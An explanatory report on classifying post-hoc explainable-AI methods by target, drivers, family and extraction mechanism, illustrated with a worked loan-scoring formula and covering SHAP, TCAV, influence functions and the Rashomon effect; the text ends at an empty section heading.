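# Classifying post-hoc explanation methods by target, drivers, family and extraction mechanism, and choosing among them

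## Post-hoc explanation and the four-part classification

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field concerned with making the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Post-hoc explanation is the branch of XAI that explains models after they have been trained, without changing them. People use it when they already have a model, usually one that predicts well, and want to know why it produces its outputs.

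*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, found more than 200 articles that aimed to develop new explainability methods, and that count is now six years old. Such methods can differ widely in what they return, such as a list of numbers or a changed version of the input, and in whether they need the model's internal weights or only its outputs. In July 2019, an article on the website Towards Data Science proposed sorting post-hoc methods by four properties: what the method explains, the factors it uses to explain it, the form the explanation takes and the computation that produces it.

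### Trained models and their opacity

A trained model is a function f that takes in features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which are recorded properties of a case (such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel), and returns an output f(x). The task is called regression if the output is a number, such as a credit score, and classification if it is a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". A training algorithm searches for f among a large set of candidate functions that differ in their weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. It tunes the weights until f(x) is close to the known answers on a set of examples, after which f is fixed.

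Nobody can follow all the arithmetic behind a neural network's prediction, even though the network is a fixed rule and anyone who holds its weights can compute any output. The network sends its input through many layers of multiplication by weights, with non-linear steps along the way, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*). Following a few of them would not help much, because the weights interact and no single weight measures how much an input such as income matters.

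Secrecy is another source of opacity. A short formula that a bank keeps secret is as opaque to the customer as a large network. Pastor (2024), in the Politecnico di Torino course slides *Explainable AI*, lists several places where opacity can occur: the data, the system, the learned function, and the intentions and business model behind the product. Post-hoc methods work on the learned function, so they might show a customer that savings drove a score, but not why the bank wanted that sort of score.

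### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

A developer can avoid opacity by restricting the search during training to functions that people can read, which Molnar calls interpretability by design. Linear regression is the simplest case. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, so a person can read each feature's effect from its weight. A short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions, is another example. In a well-known medical case that Pastor retells, an interpretable model of pneumonia risk had learned that a history of asthma goes with a lower chance of dying. Experts could see that pattern in the model, so they could decide not to trust it.

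Here too, larger models are harder to read, whether they are deep trees or linear models with hundreds of features. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if for any models. A second difficulty is that several models can predict about equally well yet read quite differently. This is called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film of four incompatible accounts of one crime. Understanding one of these models may therefore reveal nothing beyond that model.

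Post-hoc explanation starts with a model that already exists. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) states the underlying assumption that the function f is given, having been chosen because it suited the task best, and that explaining it is a separate job from building it. This separation is the main attraction of the post-hoc approach. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that most of the XAI literature is post-hoc because black-box models, whose workings people cannot read, often outperform interpretable ones. However, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes the trade-off between transparency and predictive power as much disputed.

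A post-hoc explanation is computed separately from the model, so it can misdescribe the model. This can't happen with a short linear formula, where the model itself is the explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

Some post-hoc methods are more exposed to the problem than others. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. Molnar considers it well suited to justifying a prediction because both outputs really come from the model. Attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, give each feature a number for its share in the prediction or its influence on it. Molnar regards these methods as a kind of model laid on top of the original one, and therefore thinks they may be a poor basis for justifying high-stakes decisions. This concern goes back to the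 computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

A developer can also train a model to give reasons along with its predictions, using examples that people have annotated with their own reasons. This is not post-hoc explanation, because it changes the training. Faithfulness is still a problem because, as Pastor notes, the reasons may match what people expect to hear rather than how the model reached its prediction.

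Interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation overlap in places. Linear regression is the standard example of a model that is interpretable by design. Molnar observes that multiplying each feature by its weight, then subtracting the average of that product over the data, gives Shapley values, which most people class as a post-hoc method. The model remains as readable as before. The term "post-hoc" means only that the computation is done after training, whether the model is a neural network or a sum of two terms.

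### Two standard distinctions

Practitioners first sort post-hoc methods into local and global. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why an applicant scored 6, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as what generally raises scores. Global methods usually work with averages, which can be true but useless to the person asking. For example, having a guarantor may raise scores on average but not change a particular applicant's score. Local explanations are also easier to produce, because a complicated function often behaves simply near a single input. Pastor puts subgroups between the two, for questions such as how a model treats applicants under 25.

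The other distinction concerns access to the model. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The user changes the inputs and observes how the outputs change. A model-specific method needs the model's internals, or works only for one type of model. One example is finding the images that most strongly activate a given unit of a neural network.

With a model-agnostic method, a developer can replace the model and keep the same type of explanation, whereas someone who has been reading linear weights must start again after switching to a set of rules. Molnar argues that model-specific methods are better for learning about the model itself, and for neural networks they can need little computation because they can use the network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes). Often there is no choice, as when an outside auditor can only submit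 test cases and so has to use a model-agnostic method.

Whether a method is local or global does not determine whether it is model-agnostic or model-specific. LIME is local and model-agnostic. Permutation feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows, is global and model-agnostic. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered for one image, are local and, in their usual gradient form, model-specific. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also mentions post-hoc methods that people can apply either locally or globally.

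### The 2019 scheme

Classifying explanation methods as local or global, and as model-agnostic or model-specific, leaves out a lot. Two methods can both be local and model-agnostic while one produces a list of scores and the other a counterfactual, a difference a loan applicant would notice at once. This report uses a scheme that makes more distinctions, classifying methods by target, drivers, family and extraction mechanism.

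The four-part classification comes from *The How of Explainable AI: Post-modelling Explainability*, published in Towards Data Science on 31 July 2019. The article is the third part of a series. The first part covers explainability at the dataset stage, and the second covers models designed to be explainable. The third part opens by describing both as relatively minor areas of interest compared with post-hoc explanation.

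The author was very probably Bahador Khaleghi, whom Pastor credits with the first part of the series. The notice for Khaleghi's talk at the Toronto Machine Learning Summit, *An Explanation of What, Why, and how of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2020), follows the same plan of before, during and after modelling, and advertises a "novel taxonomy of post-modelling explainability methods". It also shows the link to industry, as it describes Khaleghi as the former technical lead of the explainability team at Element AI, a Montreal company that the software firm ServiceNow has since bought.

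The scheme classifies post-hoc explanation methods by target, drivers, family and extraction mechanism. The 2019 name for the last part is "estimator", but this report uses "extraction mechanism" because it describes the job more directly. One example of a post-hoc method is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It queries the model on altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the results.

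| Part | Meaning | In LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the method explains: one prediction, the whole model's behaviour, one internal unit | One prediction |
| Drivers | What the method explains it by: input features, concepts, training examples, internal components | Input features |
| Family | The form in which the explanation reaches its reader: scores, rules, counterfactuals, examples | Importance scores |
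| Extraction mechanism | The computation that produces the explanation | Changes to the input around the case in question |

The two standard distinctions are local versus global, which describes the target, and model-agnostic versus model-specific, which mostly describes the extraction mechanism. Neither describes the drivers or the family. Other taxonomies do sort methods by form, but some mix form and scope in a single list. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* lists "example-based" methods, including counterfactuals, alongside "local scope" methods, although a counterfactual normally explains a single prediction and so is also local.

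### A refused loan

One small example runs through everything that follows. A lender scores applicants on three features: income I, savings S and whether they have a guarantor, G, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. Income and savings are in units of the lender's choosing and cannot be negative. The score is

f(I, S, G) = 3·min(I, 1) + S + 2·S·G

and the lender approves anyone who scores 7 or more.

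The first term adds three points per unit of income up to an income of 1, and nothing for income above that. The second adds one point per unit of savings. The third adds two more points per unit of savings if the applicant has a guarantor, so a guarantor adds no points for an applicant with no savings.

The applicant has I = 2, S = 1 and G = 1. The score is 3·1 + 1 + 2·1·1 = 6, and the lender refuses the loan.

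Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare with the input they explain. Here the baseline is an applicant with I = S = G = 0, whose score is 0.

This formula is useful because the reader can see it and check each method's output against what the function really does. The applicant cannot see it, and asks the lender, "Why was I refused?"

Pastor's sample answer to such a question is that the lender rejected the request because the applicant's income was "insufficient or unstable". For this applicant, at least "insufficient" would be false, because income already earns all the points it can and no raise would lift the score above 6. The lender therefore needs an answer that comes from f, but the question leaves all four parts of the scheme open.

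The target of the explanation could be the score of 6, the refusal, or the lender's general policy, depending on what the applicant is asking. The score and the refusal are easy to confuse, but they need different explanations here. The applicant has gained six points and lost none compared with the baseline, so an explanation of the score lists only things in the applicant's favour. An explanation of the refusal has to address the one missing point.

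The choice of drivers is also open. Income, savings and the guarantor are the obvious candidates, but the driver could instead be a broader concept, such as financial security. If the lender fitted the formula to past loans, the drivers could be the earlier borrowers whose records determined the weights. A driver could also be a component of the formula, such as the term that multiplies savings by guarantor.

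Even if the parties agree on the refusal as the target and the three features as drivers, the explanation can take several forms. It might be a rule that no applicant with savings of 1 or less gets a loan, whatever their income and guarantor, because their score can't exceed 6. It might be a counterfactual that with savings of 4/3 and all else the same, the score would have been exactly 7. It might also be a number for each feature, or the file of a similar applicant who got the loan. The rule and the counterfactual are both correct, but the counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

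The last part of the classification is the extraction mechanism. Somebody with the formula could work from its terms, while somebody without it could submit altered applications and compare the scores, but would have to decide how to alter them. Slightly changing this applicant's income doesn't change the score, because the income is well above the cap, but removing the income entirely lowers it. One tester would therefore conclude that income is irrelevant and another that it matters a good deal, even though both tested the same applicant and the same formula.

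## The target: what is being explained

A post-hoc method needs a quantity to explain, called the target. "Explain the model" does not specify a target, and "explain the refusal" does so only once someone chooses a number to represent the refusal. Two methods with different targets can give different answers that are both correct.

### Targets as quantities

The table lists common targets. In the fourth row, ℓ is a loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome y.

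| Target | Quantity | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| One output | f(x) | Why did this applicant score 6? |
| Difference between two class scores | f_cat(x) − f_dog(x) | Why "cat" rather than "dog"? |
| Average output in a subgroup | Mean of f(x) over the group | Why do applicants under 25 score low? |
| Loss over a dataset | Mean of ℓ(f(x), y) | Which features make the model accurate? |
| Variance of the predictions | Var(f(X)) | Which features make scores differ? |
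| Activation of an internal unit | a(x) | What does this unit respond to? |
| Probability of a token | p(t given the prompt) | Why did this word come next? |
| Probability of a whole answer | p(t₁ given the prompt) × p(t₂ given the prompt and t₁) × … | Why this answer? |

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) analyses 26 methods, most of which explain individual predictions. A developer can often change the target and keep the rest of the method. SHAP divides one prediction among the features. LossSHAP does the same for the model's error on one case, and SAGE does it for the model's error over a whole dataset. LossSHAP needs the true outcome, which a lender never learns for an applicant it turned away.

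Loss and variance are easy to confuse because both describe the model over many cases. As *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) explains, variance shows which features change the predictions, while loss shows which ones improve them. If having a guarantor had no bearing on repayment, that feature would still account for some of the variance in the lender's scores, because the formula uses it, but it would not make the scores more accurate.

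The last two rows concern language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer applies only to its exact wording, so a paraphrase has its own probability and may have a different explanation.

The scale of the output being explained also matters. Many classifiers compute log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then convert them to a probability, p. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a medical triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds by more than a third, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so someone explaining the probability would conclude that the sign hardly mattered.

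Averages do not carry over between the two scales either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal chance. Their average is 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives about 1.05. This is why *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all methods compared on a model to explain the same quantity, since they might otherwise disagree only because their targets differ.

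### The score, the refusal and the gap

In the lending example, the refused applicant's question could concern any of three quantities:

- the score, f(x) = 6
- the decision, d(x), which is 1 (approve) if f(x) ≥ 7 and 0 (refuse) otherwise, so here d(x) = 0
- the gap to the threshold, 7 − f(x) = 1

One way to explain the score is to reset each feature in turn to its baseline value of 0. The score falls by 3 without the income, by 3 without the savings and by 2 without the guarantor. Applying the same method to the decision gives every feature a zero, because no combination of resets raises the score to 7 and so the decision never changes. These zeros are correct, but the lender would also refuse the baseline applicant, so there is no difference in outcome to explain.

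Explaining the refusal requires a comparison with somebody who passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* makes this kind of comparison to produce adverse-action reasons, the reasons a lender gives for turning someone down. An approved applicant with I = 1, S = 2 and G = 1 scores 9. The refused applicant scores 3 points lower, entirely because of savings. The refused applicant's higher income adds no extra points.

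The gap is a constant minus the score, so its attributions against the zero baseline are the score's attributions with the signs reversed. But people usually ask about a gap because they want to close it, which here means raising savings to 4/3, as in the earlier counterfactual.

The threshold is not part of f, so if the lender lowered it to 6, every explanation of the score would stay the same. But the applicant would get the loan, and losing any one of the three features would now reverse the decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that explaining a prediction and explaining the decision based on it are different tasks. They also note that refusing credit is not the same as predicting default, since a lender might accept a risky borrower at a high interest rate.

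In their simplest example, the most important feature for the score is irrelevant to the decision. The example has three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a score of A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22. The system acts if the score is at least 1. They computed Shapley values by switching the features on one at a time and averaging each feature's effect over all possible orders. For the score, A₃ gets 10 and the other two get 6 each. For the decision, A₃ gets 0 and the other two get 0.5 each, because A₃ adds nothing until A₁ or A₂ is present, and by then the score has already reached 1.

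### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. In the four-part scheme, these are the target and the drivers. An explanation also needs a link between the two. The link may be only an association, or it may be causal, in which case changing the explanans changes the explanandum.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) traces much of the confusion in XAI to unclear explananda, the things being explained. It lists three candidates: the model's prediction, the real outcome the model is meant to predict, and an element inside the model. For the lender, these could be the score, whether the applicant would repay, and the term that multiplies savings by guarantor. The explanans, the thing that does the explaining, can be just as unclear. "Income" may mean the number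 on the application form or the money the applicant earns. The number on the form affects the score directly, but whether earning more makes people more likely to repay is a question about borrowers, not the model.

One of Freiesleben and König's examples is a dispute about altered inputs. A method that removes a feature has to put something in its place, and researchers disagree about whether the replacement should fit a loan applicant's other features. They call an explanation "true to the data" if the replacement has to fit and "true to the model" if it doesn't. Freiesleben and König think such disputes are often about what is being explained, which seems right. Somebody testing the lender's software may want to try bizarre applications, while somebody studying borrowers has little use for an applicant who could not exist. Freiesleben and König prefer realistic inputs for most purposes,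 because models that fit the same data equally well can give different outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

### The model and the world

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for examining a model. An auditor wants to know about the model itself, including how it handles unrealistic inputs, while a scientist wants to use the model to learn about the world.

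Explaining how a model uses a feature can need a different calculation from explaining how that feature relates to the outcome in the data. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) explained a model that estimates footballers' market value. When they varied age and kept everything else fixed, the average prediction fell about fivefold with age. But they suspected that younger players have lower skills, so they also plotted the average value at each age in the data. The first curve describes how the model uses age. It is a poor guide to what a typical 18-year-old is worth, because it gives the 18-year-old the skills of an established player.

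Freiesleben and colleagues show how a scientist can get from the model to the world. Their imaginary researcher wants to know how pupils' maths grades relate to their Portuguese grades. A neural network that uses all the available features predicts maths grades much better than a linear model with the Portuguese grade alone (a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0), but its individual weights don't correspond to anything about the pupils. The researcher therefore treats the network as a whole. For each Portuguese grade p, the quantity of interest is

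E[Y | P = p] = E[m(X) | P = p]

where Y is the maths grade, P is the Portuguese grade and m is the best possible predictor from all the features X. In practice the researcher puts the trained network in place of m and averages its predictions over pupils who have roughly that Portuguese grade.

This introduces two errors, one because the network is not the best possible predictor and the other because the number of pupils is finite. In the example, the estimates were fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and very uncertain outside that range, mostly because of the first error. The error bands are valid only if the training algorithm finds the best predictor on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test. Even a precise estimate would show only an association, so a school could not use it to determine whether better Portuguese teaching would raise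 maths grades.

### Equally good models with different attributions

Suppose every past borrower in the lender's files had a guarantor. A second formula, h(I, S, G) = 3·min(I, 1) + 3·S, would then fit the files exactly as well as f, because the two are equal whenever G = 1. Both give the applicant a score of 6, but removing the guarantor lowers the score by 2 points under f and doesn't change it under h. Each result is correct for its own formula, and we cannot tell from the files whether guarantors matter.

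*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) measured how often models that predict alike have different attributions. It used 24 datasets from fields such as credit, medicine and criminal justice, with between 4 and 856 features each. On every dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model, logistic regression, with each of three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. Average accuracy ranged from 0.792 for logistic regression to 0.827 for XGBoost.

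Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values for five models and compared every pair of models by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the features identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The comparison covered only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, 68.3% of cases on average. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

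The two models' top three features, which people would look at first, differed in 76.8% of pairs. On census data, the main features in XGBoost's explanations of income predictions were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while those in logistic regression's explanations were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and not the other, even though both made the same predictions for the 200 people examined.

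Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, and regards a controlled test on 20 datasets as the best evidence. With identical training data, XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, while pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears.

The study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve almost no random choices, so each pair was probably two copies of the same model. Explanations did differ when the tree models differed, with the random forest and LightGBM averaging only 0.587.

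Some of the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement may also come from the extraction mechanism. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two methods remove features differently. The gap was 0.261 for SHAP on all 24 datasets, but 0.078 on five datasets for LIME, which uses the same procedure for both types of model. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear approximation.

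More fundamentally, the models agreed only on the class. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 can both count as a yes, but SHAP normally explains the number behind the class. It also queries each model on altered inputs, where the models may disagree. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, SHAP with the same settings would give them the same values, whatever their type. The disagreement between their SHAP values is therefore no evidence that SHAP misdescribes the models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers a quality measure faulty if it favours the same explanation for two models that predict alike but weight their features differently.

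The disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who reads attributions as facts about the world. Thackshanaramana also used data on COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost's explanations and age in logistic regression's. Both explanations can be accurate about their models, but they can't both identify the main cause of reoffending. This is the Rashomon effect again, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that it affects even perfectly faithful explanations.

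A sensible check is to train several models and see which attributions they share. In Thackshanaramana's data, when four models' explanations of a case had an average correlation above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When the correlation was below 0.5, it did so 34.1% of the time. These cut-offs come from the same datasets as the results, so they may work less well elsewhere. Models trained on the same biased records can also agree and still be wrong about the world.

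Attributions do not always vary this much. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features, then compared five types of model, all with low error. The Shapley value for credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4, against a true value of 31.25. All five models correctly ranked credit inquiries first and credit history second, and only the bottom two features ever changed places, though Li stresses the differences. Real data rarely have independent features or such a simple formula.

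Li also separates four levels of target, each of which demands stronger evidence than the one before. The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower chance of dying shows why they matter:

| What the claim is about | Evidence needed | Claim in the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted model | Faithfulness to the model | The model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma |
| The observed data | An accurate description of the sample | Patients with asthma in these records died less often |
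| The population | A pattern that holds beyond the sample | Similar patients elsewhere also die less often |
| The causal mechanism | Causal evidence, such as an experiment | Asthma protects people with pneumonia |

The first two claims, and perhaps the third, can be true while the fourth is false. The usual explanation is that hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. Without further evidence, an attribution supports only the first claim. For the refused loan applicant, the first level is enough, because the lender's formula produced the refusal whether or not savings make people more likely to repay.

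## The drivers: what the explanation points to

The drivers of an explanation are the things it points to. The four main kinds require different access and answer different questions.

| Driver | What the method needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Outputs for altered inputs, or gradients | Which parts of this input does the output depend on? |
| Concepts | Examples of the concept and access to a layer of the network | Does the model respond to this idea? |
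| Training examples | The training data, plus the weights or the means to retrain | Which records made the model behave this way? |
| Internal components | Access to the model's internal values | Which part of the model does the work? |

Research on the four drivers is uneven. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concepts were the topic of 31% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability (the study of internal components) of 19%, feature attribution of 18% and training examples of only 2%. The figures are rough because the categories overlap and the model was checked against a human reader only 25 times, agreeing in 22.

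### Input features

Input features are the easiest drivers to work with, because anyone who can submit inputs can alter them and see how the output changes. But the explanation is only as meaningful as the features. A loan applicant can understand an explanation based on savings, but a single pixel means nothing to someone looking at a photograph. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that pixel-level explanations are vulnerable to small variations that don't affect how the image looks.

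The usual remedy is to group the features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that do this for images. Occlusion covers part of the image with a grey square and records how the prediction changes, while RISE alters several regions at once and combines the results. Someone still has to choose the boundaries of the regions. If a square covers half a dog's ear and some grass, occlusion gives one number for both, so a reader can't tell which of the two mattered.

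Correlated features are harder to deal with. Suppose the lender's form asked for both monthly and annual pay. A model could rely on either, and retraining might change which one it uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable across retrained models and complete (free of ties) at once. A faithful, complete ranking for one model may change when the model is retrained. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves the correlated features tied. As with the equally accurate models in the previous section, the instability matters to a researcher studying pay in general, not to an applicant assessed by one model.

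### Interactions between features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the lending example, savings and the guarantor interact through the term 2·S·G. The table shows the applicant's score with and without each of them while income stays the same.

| | No guarantor | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | 3 | 3 |
| Savings of 1 | 4 | 6 |

Savings alone add 1 point and a guarantor alone adds nothing, but together they add 3. The interaction is the 2 points that the separate effects leave out (6 − 4 − 3 + 3 = 2).

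Those 2 points belong to neither feature alone. If a tester removes one feature at a time, the interaction is counted twice: savings get 3 points and the guarantor gets 2, although the pair adds only 3. If the tester instead starts with neither feature and adds each one alone, the interaction is left out, so savings get 1 point and the guarantor gets 0. Shapley values split the interaction equally, giving savings 2 points and the guarantor 1. These add up to the correct total of 3, but the equal split is a convention.

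An explanation can avoid the split by treating the interaction as a separate driver, which gives income 3, savings 1, and savings together with the guarantor 2. For smooth models, Integrated Hessians finds interactions from second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one feature changes as another changes. Here the second derivative is 2 everywhere for savings and guarantor, and 0 for income and savings.

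A model can have far more possible interactions than anyone would read. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Interactions also depend on the baseline. The approved applicant in the earlier comparison had a guarantor too, so with that baseline, the difference in savings explains the whole 3-point gap.

### Concepts

A concept is an idea that people use but that need not be among the model's inputs, such as "striped" for an image classifier. The best-known method for concepts is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst takes these steps:

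1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the training data, and in one case 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that the units output, in one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear boundary between the striped activations and the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
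4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the picture's activations, h is the function that turns them into the zebra score, and ∇h is its gradient. The result, called the sensitivity, is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move in the striped direction.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.
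6. Repeat the process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction.

For a layer with just two units, the gradient might be (2, −1) and the vector (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so this picture counts in favour of stripes. The final test is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of a network that Kim and colleagues studied, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it.

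Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the image. TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, and were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were right.

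TCAV can also reveal unintended associations. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a standard image classifier. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the concept's score suggested a plausible cause of this error.

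### Weaknesses of concept scores

A concept vector may not represent what its label says. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, identify three reasons:

- Vectors for the same concept in different layers can have different effects on the output.
- A vector can be entangled with another concept, so that "striped" also picks up "red".
- A vector can depend on position, and so represent stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes in general.

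They recommend testing several layers, checking how the vectors for related concepts overlap, and looking for effects of position. When they applied these checks to a skin-cancer classifier, entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable, and changing the set of non-concept pictures substantially changed what a vector meant.

Counting only the sign of the sensitivity can also make a feature with no effect look the same as one with a negative effect. In the lending formula, a small change in income does not change the score of anyone whose income is above 1. If an analyst applied TCAV's count to those applicants, the result for income would be 0, the same as for a feature that lowers every applicant's score.

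The TCAV score can also be unstable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, text, tables and image–text models. But the score often kept varying, however many random examples they used. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign.

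Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose fitting one accurate vector to all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives a near-zero sensitivity a value of about one half. They show, under a simplified statistical model, that this can match the average of the multiple-run method with no more variance. Their remedy deals with the cause directly, because the yes-or-no count makes small changes matter so much. Averaging has the practical advantage that existing TCAV software already does it.

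### Training examples

Training examples are the drivers when we ask where the model's behaviour came from. In the previous section, every past borrower had a guarantor, so nobody could tell from the files whether guarantors mattered. The record of one borrower without a guarantor could have decided between the two formulas. Attribution to the applicant's own features would not reveal how much depended on that record.

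The ideal test is to delete one training example, retrain the model and see how its output changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and with a million examples it means training a million models. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. The influence of a training example z on a test case t is

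I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, the model's error on one case.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's weights. It describes how the weights would have to change to fit z better or worse.
- ∇L(t) is the same for the test case, and ᵀ means that the formula multiplies it with the rest entry by entry and adds up the products.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.
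- H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. It converts the pull of one example into an actual movement of the weights.

I(z, t) is the rate at which the loss on t changes as z gets more weight in training. Deleting z from a training set of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the loss on t should change by about −I(z, t)/n.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts 5 for everyone, the average of 100 past outcomes. The loss is half the squared error, so H = 1. One past outcome was 9, which gives a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4, and the new case turns out to be 6, which gives a gradient of 5 − 6 = −1. The influence is −(−1)(1)(−4) = −4, so deleting the 9 should raise the loss on the new case by 4/100 = 0.04. Recomputing the average without the 9 raises that loss by 0.041.

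The sign convention for influence scores varies between papers. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the signs, so a positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, takes the most computation. A network with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a million weights, which is a small network today, that means a trillion entries and about 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix by using an iterative method to estimate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. They then reuse that product for every training example.

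Their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also found training images that shared the test image's label but made the model less likely to classify that image correctly, because the model treated the two as very different. A search for the most similar training images would miss these images.

The theory assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard mathematical fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving out one example. That effect is also unstable, since retraining with a different random seed can change it.

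Deleting one example at a time also misses interactions, as it did with savings and the guarantor. If two records are identical, deleting either one may change almost nothing, even though deleting both would matter. Adding up individual influences does not solve this. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) found that the standard approximation can be inaccurate for groups, because removing many examples can change the weights a lot. Including second-order terms brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

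### Alternatives to influence functions

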